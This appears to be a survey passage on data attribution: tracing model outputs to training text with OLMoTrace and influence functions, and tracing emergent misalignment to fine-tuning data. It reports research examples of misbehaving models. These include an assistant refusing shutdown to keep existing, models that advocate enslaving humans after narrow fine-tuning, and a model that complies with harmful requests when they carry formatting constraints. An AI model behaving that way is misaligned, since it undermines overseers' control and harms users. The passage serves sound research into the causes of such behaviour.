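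This evidence supports a claim about moles, but the network may be using something else. In 2018, members of the team behind the melanoma detector reported that their algorithm was more likely to call a mole malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, which doctors often place next to a suspicious mole. Decades of research on the appearance of melanoma cannot support a prediction based on the ruler, so we also need to know which features the model uses.

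Sullivan accepts much of this. She writes that people must extract a model's pattern correctly before comparing it with the world, and that the standard should be higher when a mistake could do more harm. Claims that faces reveal character have helped to justify racism and eugenics, so she demands stronger evidence for the sexual-orientation model, both about the world and about the model's inner workings. She notes that saliency maps highlighted makeup and hairstyle, which undermines the claim that the model relied on facial structure.

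The harm an error could cause can also be a reason to act on weaker evidence. Kosinski and Wang warn that dismissing their result could leave gay people exposed to surveillance. This concern is compatible with demanding strong evidence if we separate the claims. Acting on a possible threat to privacy may require only moderate evidence that the prediction works, while accepting a biological theory of orientation requires strong evidence about its cause.

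Sullivan's view is also hard to apply to discoveries, because when a model finds a pattern that nobody knew about, no independent evidence for it exists yet. The study of retinas by Delavari and colleagues suggests how to proceed. The researchers formed hypotheses by looking inside the model, then tested them with measurements of other people's eyes.

### Explanations that cite social structure

Sometimes the evidence that connects a label to the world is about society. Smart and Kasirzadeh illustrate their idea of a socio-structural explanation with a class in which the teacher will give only one A. Mary gets it because her essay is the best and the rules allow just one. Saying that she wrote an original and thoughtful essay isn't enough to explain her grade, because several students could have written such essays.

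They argue that biased models can need the same kind of explanation. For the health system that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, a list of important features would show that past spending mattered, but not why patients with low spending could be in poor health. To explain that, one has to know that Black patients have had less access to care, which in Ray's terms is a cause in the world that makes the feature predictive.

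Their invented hiring model shows how a neutral-looking rule can reproduce a social pattern. The model subtracts 0.1 points for each year of a long career gap. They suppose that 40% of women have gaps averaging 2.5 years and 10% of men have gaps averaging one year, so the average penalty is 0.10 points for women and 0.01 for men. To explain this tenfold difference, we have to know who usually cares for children as well as what the rule is. That knowledge suggests remedies that a list of features would not, such as giving credit for varied careers or having a person review candidates who lost points for gaps.

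Smart and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that such explanations require expertise that many developers lack, and that they are not always useful. People may also accept an explanation because it sounds right. Poor transport, mistrust of doctors and discrimination could each explain why Black patients cost less, and each needs a different remedy, but the spending records alone are not enough to tell these causes apart. The trial that randomly assigned patients to doctors is more informative because it tested one of the possible causes.

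Even developers who adopt these methods may apply them too narrowly. Mussgnug (2026), in *Interdisciplinary research*, writes that when developers of AI for schools began to check the validity of their measurements, they often kept the parts of validation they could turn into statistical tests and neglected the question of what learning is. Mussgnug suggests treating such systems as part of educational science from the start, so that their developers have to meet its standards for measuring learning.

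## Tracing a language model's output to its training text

A language model learns to predict each token of a text from the tokens before it. Its training data has no separate labels like "pneumonia", because each token is the label for the text that precedes it. The output has no single label either. It is a passage of perhaps several hundred tokens, and different parts of it may have different origins. Researchers therefore usually take as their query the log-probability that the model gives to a whole answer:

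log-probability of the answer = sum of ln *p*(token, given the prompt and the answer so far)

Language models also learn from far more data. OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, a model with about 32 billion parameters and published training data, was trained on 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. Training such a model is very expensive, so nobody can retrain it to find out what one document contributed. Researchers can search the corpus for the words of an answer, which shows where the model may have learned them. They can also estimate the influence of training documents, which is meant to show what caused the answer.

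### Searching for the same words

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that highlights the parts of an answer that appear word for word in the model's training data. It works in five steps:

1. Find the longest stretches of the answer that appear in the training data, without running past the end of a sentence.
2. Keep the stretches with the least probable wording, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
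3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each stretch, choosing at random if there are more.
4. Merge overlapping stretches, and merge extracts from the same document.
5. Rank the documents with BM25, a keyword-search formula that scores shared words and gives rare ones more weight.

The second step multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in a stretch. Four tokens that each make up 1% of the corpus give a product of 0.00000001. Three tokens with frequencies of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% give a tenth of that, so the tool ranks the shorter but rarer phrase higher.

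The first step is the hardest, because the tool can't read trillions of tokens for every answer. It uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in the alphabetical order of the text that starts there. If the corpus were "the cat sat on the mat", the list would begin with "cat sat on the mat" and end with "the cat sat on the mat" and "the mat". A search for "the cat ran" would land just before "the cat sat on the mat". The longest match must be with one of the two neighbours in the list, so a single search shows that the corpus contains "the cat" but not "the cat ran". On 98 conversations with an average answer of 458 tokens, the tool took about 4.5 seconds per answer to find the matches and retrieve the documents.

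Liu and colleagues give examples of what a user can learn from the tool. When OLMo correctly stated that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, the tool found web pages with the same words, so a user could check whether the pages were reliable. The phrase "I'm going on an adventure" in a Tolkien-style story matched hobbit fan fiction. A line of arithmetic in the answer to a competition problem appeared word for word in data from a late stage of training.

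Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents as causes of the answer or as evidence that it is true. The model could have learned about the Space Needle from any of the matching pages, or from pages that give the date in other words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that for translation, poetry or reasoning, matches do not explain how the model combined what it learned from several sources.

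Matches can also miss the part of an answer that matters most. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on moral judgments by OLMo-2-32B. Of the tokens that matched training text, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in the decision. Decisions are probably much shorter than the reasoning, which would account for some of the difference, but the matches still do little to help a user understand why the model made its decision.

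Small changes in wording can hide a real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name breaks a long match into short pieces that many documents share. The study measured mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which gives a method 1 if the true source comes first, ½ if it comes second, and so on, then averages over the queries. For snippets longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace's MRR was 30 to 45 percentage points below that of a method that compares sets of small fingerprints.

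### Estimating influence at this scale

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest model anyone had applied them to before had 300 million. The researchers had to approximate the Hessian and then compare the query with a very large number of training passages.

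For the Hessian they used EK-FAC, whose two small tables per layer work because the gradient for a single weight is a product of the weight's input and the gradient at its output. The curvature for the weight is then roughly

average of (input² × output gradient²)

An older method, K-FAC, averages the two squares separately and multiplies the averages. Suppose both squares are 1 for half the tokens and 9 for the other half. The true average of the product is (1 + 81)/2 = 41, but K-FAC gives 5 × 5 = 25. EK-FAC corrects this by measuring the average along each main direction of the curvature, which gives 41 here.

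Grosse and colleagues tested the method on small networks and on a language model with 810 million parameters. Its scores were about as accurate as those from the much slower series method that Koh and Liang used, and more accurate than a simple comparison of gradients. But the researchers measured accuracy against the response that Bae and colleagues had described, in which the model stays close to its trained state, rather than against the result of retraining. The general weaknesses of influence functions therefore still apply.

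Computing the gradients of the training passages takes more computation, because a simple search would have to repeat it for every query. Grosse and colleagues tried using keyword search to select 10,000 candidates for each query, but this would miss any influential passage that shares few words with the query. Their main solution was to compress the query gradients so that hundreds fit in memory and can all be processed in one pass through the training passages. In most experiments they searched at least 10 million passages, only a fraction of the corpus.

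*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduces TrackStar, a method that compresses the gradients of the training passages. It computes each gradient once, stores the compressed version and reuses it for every later query. For a model with 8 billion parameters, it reduces each gradient to 65,536 numbers.

Random compression can approximately preserve the dot product used to compare two gradients. For example, the gradients (3, 1) and (2, −1) have a dot product of 3 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 5. Each gradient can be compressed to one number by giving each position a random sign, the same for both gradients, and adding up the entries. The product of the two sums is 4 × 1 = 4 if the signs match and 2 × 3 = 6 if they differ, so it averages 5, the original dot product. A compressed gradient contains thousands of such sums, and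 averaging their products gives a value close to 5. TrackStar uses random numbers drawn from a bell curve instead of random signs, but the principle is the same.

TrackStar also makes three corrections. Before compression, it scales down parameters whose gradients are usually large. After compression, it applies an approximate Hessian that gives less weight to what the queries have in common, such as the standard wording of a quiz question. Finally, it scales all gradients to the same length, which limits outliers much as relative influence does. With these changes, Chang and colleagues could search all 365 million passages (160 billion tokens) in their model's training data.

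### More abstract influence in larger models

Grosse and colleagues compared models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. In one query, a user asks an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and the assistant refuses because it would prefer to continue existing and learning. For the smallest model, the top 20 passages shared short strings of words with the assistant's answer but had little to do with its meaning. One was about Anglican churches in colonial America that had grown used to "existing under their own authority". For the largest model, the top passage was a scene in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, pleads with the crew to stay, and the second was about a man struggling to survive in a desert.

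Other queries showed the same change. For a word problem about selling hair clips, an influential passage for the smallest model was a legal argument about clips on an elevator, while one for the largest was a step-by-step calculation about numbers of friends. The researchers also translated the shutdown conversation into Korean and Turkish. The English passages that had influenced the original had almost no influence on the translations in the smallest model, but their influence grew with model size. This is stronger evidence of abstraction than reading individual passages provides, because English and Korean texts share hardly any words.

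Influence was concentrated, but no single passage explained an answer. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. In the largest model, scores above 0.1 were rare, and no passage scored above 1 for any of the eight queries that Grosse and colleagues plotted. A score of 0.1 means that adding another copy of the passage would raise the answer's log-probability by 0.1, making the whole answer about 10% more likely. If an answer has 100 tokens and the model gives each a probability of ½, its log-probability is about −69, so a change of 0.1 is small by comparison.

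The researchers found no clear copying in ordinary answers from the assistant, though they do not rule out subtler forms of memorization. Famous quotations were an exception. When the query was a passage from the Gettysburg Address or the opening of *Anna Karenina*, the top 100 results all contained nearly the same text. The method can therefore detect obvious copying, which makes the failure to find it in ordinary answers more informative.

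Influence depended strongly on word order. For the prompt "The first President of the United States was", influential passages mentioned the first president and then named George Washington. When the researchers wrote passages with the two phrases in the opposite order, the influence fell almost to zero. A document can therefore state the right fact but have little influence if the answer comes before the words that match the prompt.

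The training text that is found also depends on which layers of the network are counted. Grosse and colleagues used a query about measuring inflation, to which the answer was the Consumer Price Index. When they counted only the middle third of the layers, they found a text on economic indicators that did not mention the index. The upper and lower layers led to passages that contained the phrase "Consumer Price Index". Methods that save time by using only the last layer may therefore miss the more abstract influences.

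Grosse and colleagues calculated influence in models that had not yet been fine-tuned, while the shutdown answer came from a larger, fine-tuned assistant. The scores can help explain why a model could give such an answer before fine-tuning, but not why the assistant gave it instead of agreeing to the shutdown.

### Documents that show a procedure

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used EK-FAC to compare how models answer factual questions with how they solve simple mathematical problems. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and a sample of 5 million training documents (2.5 billion tokens). They gave each model 40 factual questions and 40 problems on two-step arithmetic, slopes of lines and linear equations.

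In three of the four combinations of model and problem type, a document that influenced the solution to one problem tended to have a similar influence on others of the same type. This was especially clear for slope problems. The slope of a line through two points is the change in height divided by the change in horizontal position, so a page that explains this formula can help with any pair of points. For most slope problems, the top 100 documents included several that showed how to calculate a slope, in mathematics or in computer code. Factual questions did not share documents in this way, as one would expect, since a page about the height of Mount Everest does not help with a question about a country's capital.

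Ruis and colleagues then searched the top 500 documents for the answers and found them for 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. They almost never found the answer to a mathematical problem there, even when it was elsewhere in the sample. Individual documents also usually had less influence on the solution to a problem than on a factual answer, relative to the amount of information in the text. This is good evidence that the models were not simply retrieving solutions they had seen before.

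The figures for factual questions are harder to interpret. No document in the top 500 contained the answer for 45% of the questions with the smaller model and 70% with the larger. The sample of 2.5 billion tokens may sometimes have missed the documents that stated the fact. But a document that states the fact can also rank low because other documents did more to make the answer likely. Testing this requires searching all the model's training data.

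### Stating a fact and teaching it

Chang and colleagues could make such a search. They measured whether a method finds text that states a fact, and whether the text it finds makes the model more likely to give the answer. People often assume that a method that does one also does the other. To measure the second, the team trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage and recorded the change in the answer's probability, then averaged the changes for the top ten passages.

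The experiments used 5,415 facts, such as that Carleton College is in the USA. The first was a search of 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, of which only two or three on average stated any given fact. Plain keyword search with BM25 was better than TrackStar at finding those sentences, but TrackStar was better at finding sentences that raised the probability of the answer. Many of TrackStar's top results in the training corpus did not state the fact. Some strengthened the model's general tendencies on a type of question, while others made a common name or place a more likely answer.

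The number of sentences searched also matters when judging a method. Earlier tests mixed the correct sentences with only 300 others per query. TRAK had an MRR of 0.401 in that setup, but 0.001 when it searched all 19.6 million sentences.

Chang and colleagues found that influential passages were more likely to state the fact when the model was larger or had trained on more text. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the greater abstraction that Grosse and colleagues found, because their clearest examples of it were conversations, stories and problems. For simple facts, even their smallest model's influential passages often contained the answer.

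An extra training step is also an imperfect test of influence, because it measures what a passage adds after the model has already learned from it and from the rest of its training data. If the model learned a fact from a passage early in training, training on that passage again may add little.

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) later got a different result for keyword search in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*. They trained a small model on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia and used a similar test. One step on the top BM25 result changed the probability of a generated sentence by 159% on average, compared with 3.9% for TrackStar and 1.6% for a random passage. In a small corpus, few passages may mention the subject of a sentence, so a search for a rare name can easily find the right one. Berdoz and colleagues also left out the part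 of TrackStar that adjusts for the queries. Their result shows that keyword search can sometimes find influential text as well as relevant text, but it doesn't refute Chang's result for a large model.

The researchers' own method, DABGO, makes one copy of the model more likely to produce a given sentence and another copy less likely, then looks for the training passages whose loss differs most between the two. With the top 20 passages, it changed the sentence's probability by 77%, compared with 68% for BM25 and 10% for TrackStar. They also retrained a model of literary texts from scratch without the top passages. The loss rose more than when they removed the other methods' choices, but this test covered only four sentences. DABGO ignores the direction of the difference, so a high score does not show whether a passage made the sentence more or less likely.

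### Training with and without the relevant text

A list of influential passages is easier to judge if we know which training text the model needed for its answer. In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues published a test that controls whether a model sees that text. They trained one model on a whole corpus and another on the same corpus without the text that had a chosen property, such as a rule of grammar. They kept only the queries that the first model got right and the second got wrong. The removed text must have made a difference for these queries, so an influence method should find it.

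To separate the property from everything else in a sentence, the researchers used pairs of sentences that differ only in the property. One pair was "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". They ranked each training sentence by

influence on the correct sentence − influence on the incorrect sentence

A training sentence about boys or injuries should influence both roughly equally, so it should get a score near zero. One that shows how to match "himself" to a noun should get a high score.

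They trained GPT-2-style models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text and searched a sample of 5 million sentences. The table shows the grammar results for the largest corpus. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The last column shows how many of the top ten training sentences had the property, using the best influence method for each rule.

| Rule | Correct and incorrect example | Accuracy with the text | Accuracy without it | Top ten with the property |
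|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | There are few cars / There are all cars | 98.1% | 91.3% | up to 86% |
| Words that need a negation | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 86.0% | 54.0% | up to 51% |
| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 58.7% | 44.5% | up to 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 75.0% | 49.9% | up to 30% |

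K-FAC was the best influence method for all four rules. But keyword search did as well on word order in questions, and it was right 100% of the time on reflexive pronouns, probably because the two sentences in each pair differ only in the pronoun, so subtracting their scores amounts to searching for the right one. Keyword search did worse than influence on the other two rules, so the value of influence scores depends on whether particular words reveal the property.

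The subtraction also requires an incorrect sentence to compare with, and someone asking about an ordinary answer does not have one. When the researchers ranked training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence alone, the results were similar for quantifiers, questions and facts, but this was not enough for reflexive pronouns and words that need a negation.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested factual knowledge with a benchmark of 7,731 relations, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. A model had to choose the right answer with three different wordings. They used only facts whose two names appeared together at least ten times in the training data, which left 601 facts for the model trained on the general corpus and 3,221 for a second model trained on Wikipedia. For each fact the full model had learned, they removed every sentence that contained both names. They also removed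 sentences that contained only one of the names, unless that name was very common.

Removing all this text reduced overall accuracy surprisingly little, from 18.8% to 15.1% with the general corpus and from 20.5% to 17.3% with Wikipedia. More individual answers changed than these averages suggest. With the general corpus, the model lost 52 of the roughly 113 facts it had answered correctly, but it must have gained about 30 others. The researchers think the gains came from removing wrong answers. For example, a model trained on too few mentions of "Warsaw" to give it as the capital of other countries could correctly answer "Prague" for the Czech Republic.

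For the facts that the models did lose, at most 35% of the top ten sentences contained both names with the general corpus, and at most 26% with Wikipedia. TrackStar did best here, with K-FAC close behind. In K-FAC's results for Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences contained only one of the names, such as "Paris" without "France".

These figures are low partly because a sentence counted as a success only if it contained both names. The researchers had also removed many sentences with just one of the names, and some of these may have helped teach the model the fact even though they counted as failures. The results show that influence methods often fail to find a sentence stating the fact, but they are weaker evidence that the methods fail to find the text the model learned from.

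The same difficulty arises with grammar. Most of the top sentences that lacked the property were still related to it. For "The boy hurt himself", a related sentence would be "The boy hurt his knee", which also matches a pronoun to a boy. Such a sentence could have helped the model learn the rule, but the researchers did not retrain the models without these sentences to check. They also trained each model only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary between training runs.

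### Learning without direct examples

Sindlinger and colleagues describe several other studies that removed every direct example of a construction and found that models learned it anyway. In 2024, Misra and Mahowald removed phrases like "a beautiful five days", in which "a" comes before a plural noun. Models trained on the remaining text still treated the construction as acceptable, because they had learned from related constructions, which linguists call indirect evidence. That year, Patil and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for a range of grammatical rules, using 83 million words from Wikipedia.

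In such cases, no single passage is the source of what the model learned. A search for the construction would find nothing, and removing any one of the related sentences would probably change little. Dai and colleagues (2026) used influence functions to find which sentences supply the indirect evidence. For 15 grammatical rules, they removed the most influential sentences that were not direct examples, and accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of sentences at random. This supports the idea that at least some of the indirectly related sentences in an influence list did contribute.

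Models do not always learn from indirect evidence. Oba and colleagues (2024) added invented words to the training text. Some models saw direct examples, in which the invented word was the subject of "loves herself". Others saw indirect examples, in which the word was followed by "helping the child loves herself", so another noun came between the subject and the verb. The models learned from the direct examples but did not generalise from the indirect ones.

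This result limits the others more than it contradicts them. Misra and Mahowald removed one combination of familiar words but left many similar ones. Oba and colleagues' models had to work out how to use a new word from a few sentences, so they had much less to learn from.

Training text can also support a fact indirectly. Sindlinger and colleagues cite Christoph and colleagues (2025), whose models recalled some facts for which the researchers found no training text mentioning both names. Christoph and colleagues attribute this to what the models had learned about which answers are generally likely and about related facts. For example, a model trained on many texts about Polish cities might correctly guess that an unfamiliar town with a Polish name is in Poland, even though no training document contains that fact.

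Indirect evidence may also explain some of the quantifier results in the table. Accuracy was still 91.3% after the researchers removed the direct examples. They suspect their filter missed some, but other sentences with "there are" could also have taught the model the rule. A further test would have to remove both kinds of sentence and compare the effects.

### Tracing a part of the model

Influence functions can also trace the origin of a structure inside a model. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) mainly studied induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue a repeated pattern. If a text mentions "Zorlan Pike" and later repeats "Zorlan", an induction head makes "Pike" a more likely next word. This helps the model learn from examples in a prompt.

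The method uses the ordinary influence formula but replaces the loss on an answer with a measure of how well the head performs its function. It calculates the gradients and the approximate Hessian only for that head's parameters. (Concept Influence, another 2026 method, also replaces the loss, measuring influence on a chosen concept instead.) Chen and colleagues applied their method to four Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million parameters. They examined all the training text from the period in which the heads formed, rather than a sample.

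They then repeated the training without the most influential passages, at most 10% of the total, and the induction heads formed later or more weakly. When they instead added extra copies of those passages, the heads formed sooner. Removing or copying the same number of random passages had little effect. The researchers got similar results for previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one.

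The influential passages were often highly repetitive. They included LaTeX (code for typesetting mathematics), XML files with the same tags on every line, database records and a meaningless string of letters repeated many times. Someone looking for the source of a useful ability might not think to check such text, and a developer cleaning a dataset might well delete it. Passages that influenced one induction head also tended to help the others.

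The influential passages affected how quickly the heads formed. Chen and colleagues call them necessary for the heads to develop, but the heads eventually reached about the same strength whether the researchers removed the passages or copied them. In another test, the heads still improved noticeably when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the training passages. Many other passages could therefore also teach the model to continue a pattern.

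This experiment adds to Saphra's work on the history of models by changing the training text to link when a structure forms to particular passages. When Chen and colleagues strengthened or weakened the induction heads in this way, the models' ability to learn from a prompt also rose or fell. This supports the idea that the heads contribute to that ability, although repetitive text might also improve it through other parts of the model.

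The researchers also applied the method to OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters and again found recognisable patterns in the top passages. Because of the cost, they did not retrain these models, so the evidence that the passages caused the heads to form comes only from the small models.

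## Tracing unwanted behaviour to fine-tuning data

After training a language model on its main corpus, developers fine-tune it on a much smaller dataset, often a few thousand questions with the answers they want. Retraining on a dataset of this size takes fairly little compute, so researchers can remove the examples they suspect of causing a behaviour, retrain the model, and see whether the behaviour goes away.

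In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on computer code with security flaws, and it then advocated enslaving humans and gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to code. Researchers call this kind of broad misbehaviour after narrow fine-tuning emergent misalignment. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, reproduced it in four models by fine-tuning them on bad medical, legal or security advice. Each model answered eight open questions 30 times, and another language model graded the answers. Between 17% and 35% of the answers were misaligned, compared with less than 0.5% after fine-tuning on good advice in the same fields. The bad advice was subtle, because the researchers who compiled it had removed the openly harmful answers.

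### Which bad advice does the damage

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) examines whether all bad examples contribute equally to misalignment. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on 5,900 examples of wrong or unsafe career advice. Afterwards, about 45% of its answers to 44 test questions were misaligned. They then estimated how much each example had pushed the model toward misaligned answers and away from aligned ones, removed a fifth of the examples and retrained. For comparison, they ranked the examples with WildGuard, a program that classifies text as harmful or safe. They trained 12 models for each kind of removal.

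| Examples removed (20% of the data) | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Random | about 45% |
| Highest influence | about 40% |
| Lowest influence | almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

The examples differ in how much they contribute to the misalignment. Training on different selections of just 5% of them produced misalignment rates from 20% to 60%, and even the 5% with the lowest influence produced a misaligned model. A reader who saw only the most influential examples might wrongly conclude that a few terrible answers had spoiled an otherwise acceptable dataset.

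Picking out the most damaging examples by reading them may also be hard. In a mixture of good and bad advice, WildGuard distinguished the two almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998 against 0.9171 for influence scores. Yet filtering by influence changed the misalignment rate at least as much as filtering with WildGuard. Neither the length of an example nor its training loss predicted its effect well, and influence scores worked best on the model used to compute them, so the damage depends partly on the model. A careful human might do better than WildGuard, which was not designed to rank harmful answers by severity.

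*TAME* (Masud and Parvez, 2026) measured how much fine-tuning had raised the probability of each token in the answers, then fine-tuned fresh models while ignoring the tokens with the largest increases. This cut emergent misalignment by a factor of 23 in a Llama model and 36 in a Qwen model, while ignoring the same number of random tokens made no difference. In Llama, the important tokens seemed to have more to do with the confident tone of the bad advice than with its medical vocabulary. Someone checking the advice for medical errors might pay little attention to its tone.

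### Asking about a trait instead of an answer

An ordinary influence function scores training examples against a chosen query, and the scores depend on everything in that query. In an example from *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026), a fine-tuned model answers a question about revenge by recommending a weapon. The answer also mentions identity checks, privacy and free speech, and ordinary influence scores favoured training examples about legal terms and tax relief.

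Their method replaces the answer with a direction inside the model that stands for a trait. When a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. We can average the activations over answers that show the trait and subtract the average over answers that do not. The result is a list of numbers that points from ordinary answers toward the trait. Multiplying a new answer's activations by this list, entry by entry, and adding up the products gives the strength of the trait in that answer. Concept Influence uses this strength where the ordinary formula uses the loss on the query:

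influence on the trait = −(gradient of the trait's strength) × *H*⁻¹ × (gradient of training loss)

A positive score means that giving the example more weight should strengthen the trait. To calculate the score, Kowal and colleagues measure the trait's strength in the answers where the fine-tuned model showed it most clearly.

They tested the method on four datasets, each with half good and half bad examples. The bad halves consisted of opinions with invented statistics and conspiracy theories, insecure code, dangerous medical advice, and school mathematics with mistakes. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on each dataset, ranked the examples, removed those at the top or bottom of the ranking, and retrained. A language model then scored the results from 0 to 100 for two traits, evil and sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user too readily).

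Concept Influence did best on all four datasets at tracing evil behaviour in Qwen. Training on the full code dataset produced an evil score of about 1, while training on a small, top-ranked part of it produced a score of about 10. For sycophancy, however, an approximation that takes less compute did better on the opinion and medical advice datasets.

Two such approximations avoid computing gradients. Vector Filter measures how strongly each training answer shows the trait. Projection Difference also has the model write its own answer to the same question, and subtracts that answer's score from the training answer's score. If a training answer scores 5 and the model's own answer scores 4.8, Vector Filter gives 5 and Projection Difference gives 0.2. The lower figure is more sensible, because an example can't teach the model much if the model already answers that way.

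| Method | Time for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Vector Filter | 57 seconds |
| Projection Difference | 142 seconds |
| Ordinary influence function | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds |

The times for the last two methods exclude preparing the inverse Hessian. The approximations did well when the training examples resembled the behaviour in question, for example when the examples were dangerous medical advice and the behaviour was giving evil answers. When the harmful examples were incorrect mathematics, Vector Filter sometimes failed completely to find them, presumably because wrong sums don't resemble evil answers.

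Vector Filter nevertheless did best in a more realistic test, on a public collection of conversations that people had written to train assistants. Fine-tuning on the whole collection raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of examples that Vector Filter rated safest produced the same instruction-following score, but an evil score of 0.8.

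### Naming groups of examples

Kowal and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to show what the top examples have in common. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few features at a time. The one Vetter and colleagues used for Qwen has about 131,000 features and describes each token with 64 of them. This limit makes each feature more likely to stand for one recognisable thing, such as sarcasm. A person or a language model can name a feature by reading the text that activates it most.

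Kowal and colleagues grouped the training examples that activate the same feature and calculated the influence of each group. For the answer about revenge, the top groups under Concept Influence concerned slavery and race relations, conspiracy theories, and crime, and almost all of their influence came from the bad half of the dataset. The researchers then removed groups and retrained the model. Removing the groups that Concept Influence ranked highest changed the evil score more than removing those that ordinary influence scores ranked highest.

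A group's name can still suggest the wrong cause. Vetter and colleagues looked for features that drive emergent misalignment. In a Gemma model, strengthening one such feature made 62% of a well-behaved version's answers misaligned. They then searched a million web pages for text that activates such features, using a public corpus because the developers have not disclosed what the models were trained on. The search found stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Fine-tuning on these pages did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same material did. The subject of the text was therefore not enough, and the question-and-answer form or the way language models phrase things must also have mattered.

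### A harmful habit that nobody planned

Most research on emergent misalignment uses data made bad on purpose. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri traced a harmful behaviour that arose by accident in the open model OLMo 2 7B. It appeared during preference training, in which each example is a prompt with an accepted and a rejected answer, and the model learns to favour the accepted one. Before this stage, the model refused harmful requests. Afterwards, it still refused them on their own but often complied if they included a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit.

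The researchers took 150 requests that the model refused before preference training and obeyed after it. For each request, they subtracted the activations for the refusal from those for the harmful answer, then averaged the results to get a direction for the change in behaviour. For each of the 378,000 training pairs, they also subtracted the activations for the rejected answer from those for the accepted one, and they ranked the pairs by how closely this difference aligned with that direction.

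A reader can easily see what went wrong from the top pairs. One contained a request for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance, with the poem as the accepted answer and a refusal as the rejected one. Other top pairs also combined an objectionable request with detailed instructions about tone or format.

| Change to the training data | Fall in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% |
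| Swap the accepted and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% |
| Leave out the four worst of the 20 models that had written the data | 84% |

Removing the pairs did not reduce the model's general abilities in the researchers' tests, but swapping them slightly lowered its score in school mathematics. The ranking cost about $30 in computing, compared with $320 for a gradient method and $500 for having a language model judge the pairs. Both alternatives did better than the ranking when the researchers removed only a few pairs, but worse when they removed many.

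The third result in the table extends the explanation from the training pairs to the models that wrote them. This doesn't explain every change in behaviour. In a broader search for such changes, Goodfire also found that the model had begun to obey some harmful requests even though the related training pairs favoured refusal.

### Deleting, repeating and rewriting

*From Reweighting to Rewriting*, published in September 2026, is less encouraging about deletion. Luo, Wang and colleagues studied whether models decline to answer questions that have no reliable answer, such as when AI will take over the world. For four models with 1 billion to 7 billion parameters, they ranked the fine-tuning examples by influence on this behaviour and selected 2.5% of the data from each end of the ranking. They then retrained each model after deleting the selected examples, counting them twice, or keeping the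 questions and rewriting the answers.

Deleting the examples or counting them twice had weak and unstable effects, sometimes in the opposite direction from the one the scores predicted. Giving the examples other weights did not help. Rewriting their answers had much larger effects. The models declined to answer more often when the new answers were refusals, and less often when they were attempts to answer the question. Rewriting random examples had a smaller effect.

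The researchers found a similar pattern for harmful requests. On one test, OLMo 2 7B had a safety score of 0.792. When the researchers rewrote the examples thought to encourage refusal so that all of them refused, the score rose to 0.880, compared with 0.795 when they rewrote random examples. Deleting the selected examples lowered it slightly, to 0.784. Rewriting the selected examples to refuse also made the model refuse too often, and its score on a test of harmless requests fell from 0.516 to 0.252. Rewriting examples to comply instead lowered the safety score to 0.334 for the selected examples and 0.346 for random ones, so the choice of examples hardly mattered on this test, though it did on several others.

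Deleting examples is a more relevant test of where a behaviour came from than rewriting them, because deletion measures what the original examples contributed. Rewriting teaches the model something new, so it can show that an example is a good place to intervene without showing that the original answer caused the behaviour. Many of the selected examples were about unanswerable questions. One asked for the social security number of Alice from *Alice in Wonderland*, and the answer explained that she is fictional. Readers would probably find these examples convincing, but deleting them had no reliable effect.

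Goodfire's deletions may have worked better because they removed about 8% of the data and many of the deleted pairs directly rewarded the harmful behaviour. A smaller deletion may leave enough similar examples to make up for the deleted ones, as with the two copies of the bridge sentence.

### Learning a preference from lists of numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a model can also pick up a trait from data that seems to have nothing to do with it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the steps of the experiment:

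1. Instruct a language model, the teacher, to love cats.
2. Have it continue lists of three-digit numbers, such as 378, 232, 489, 550.
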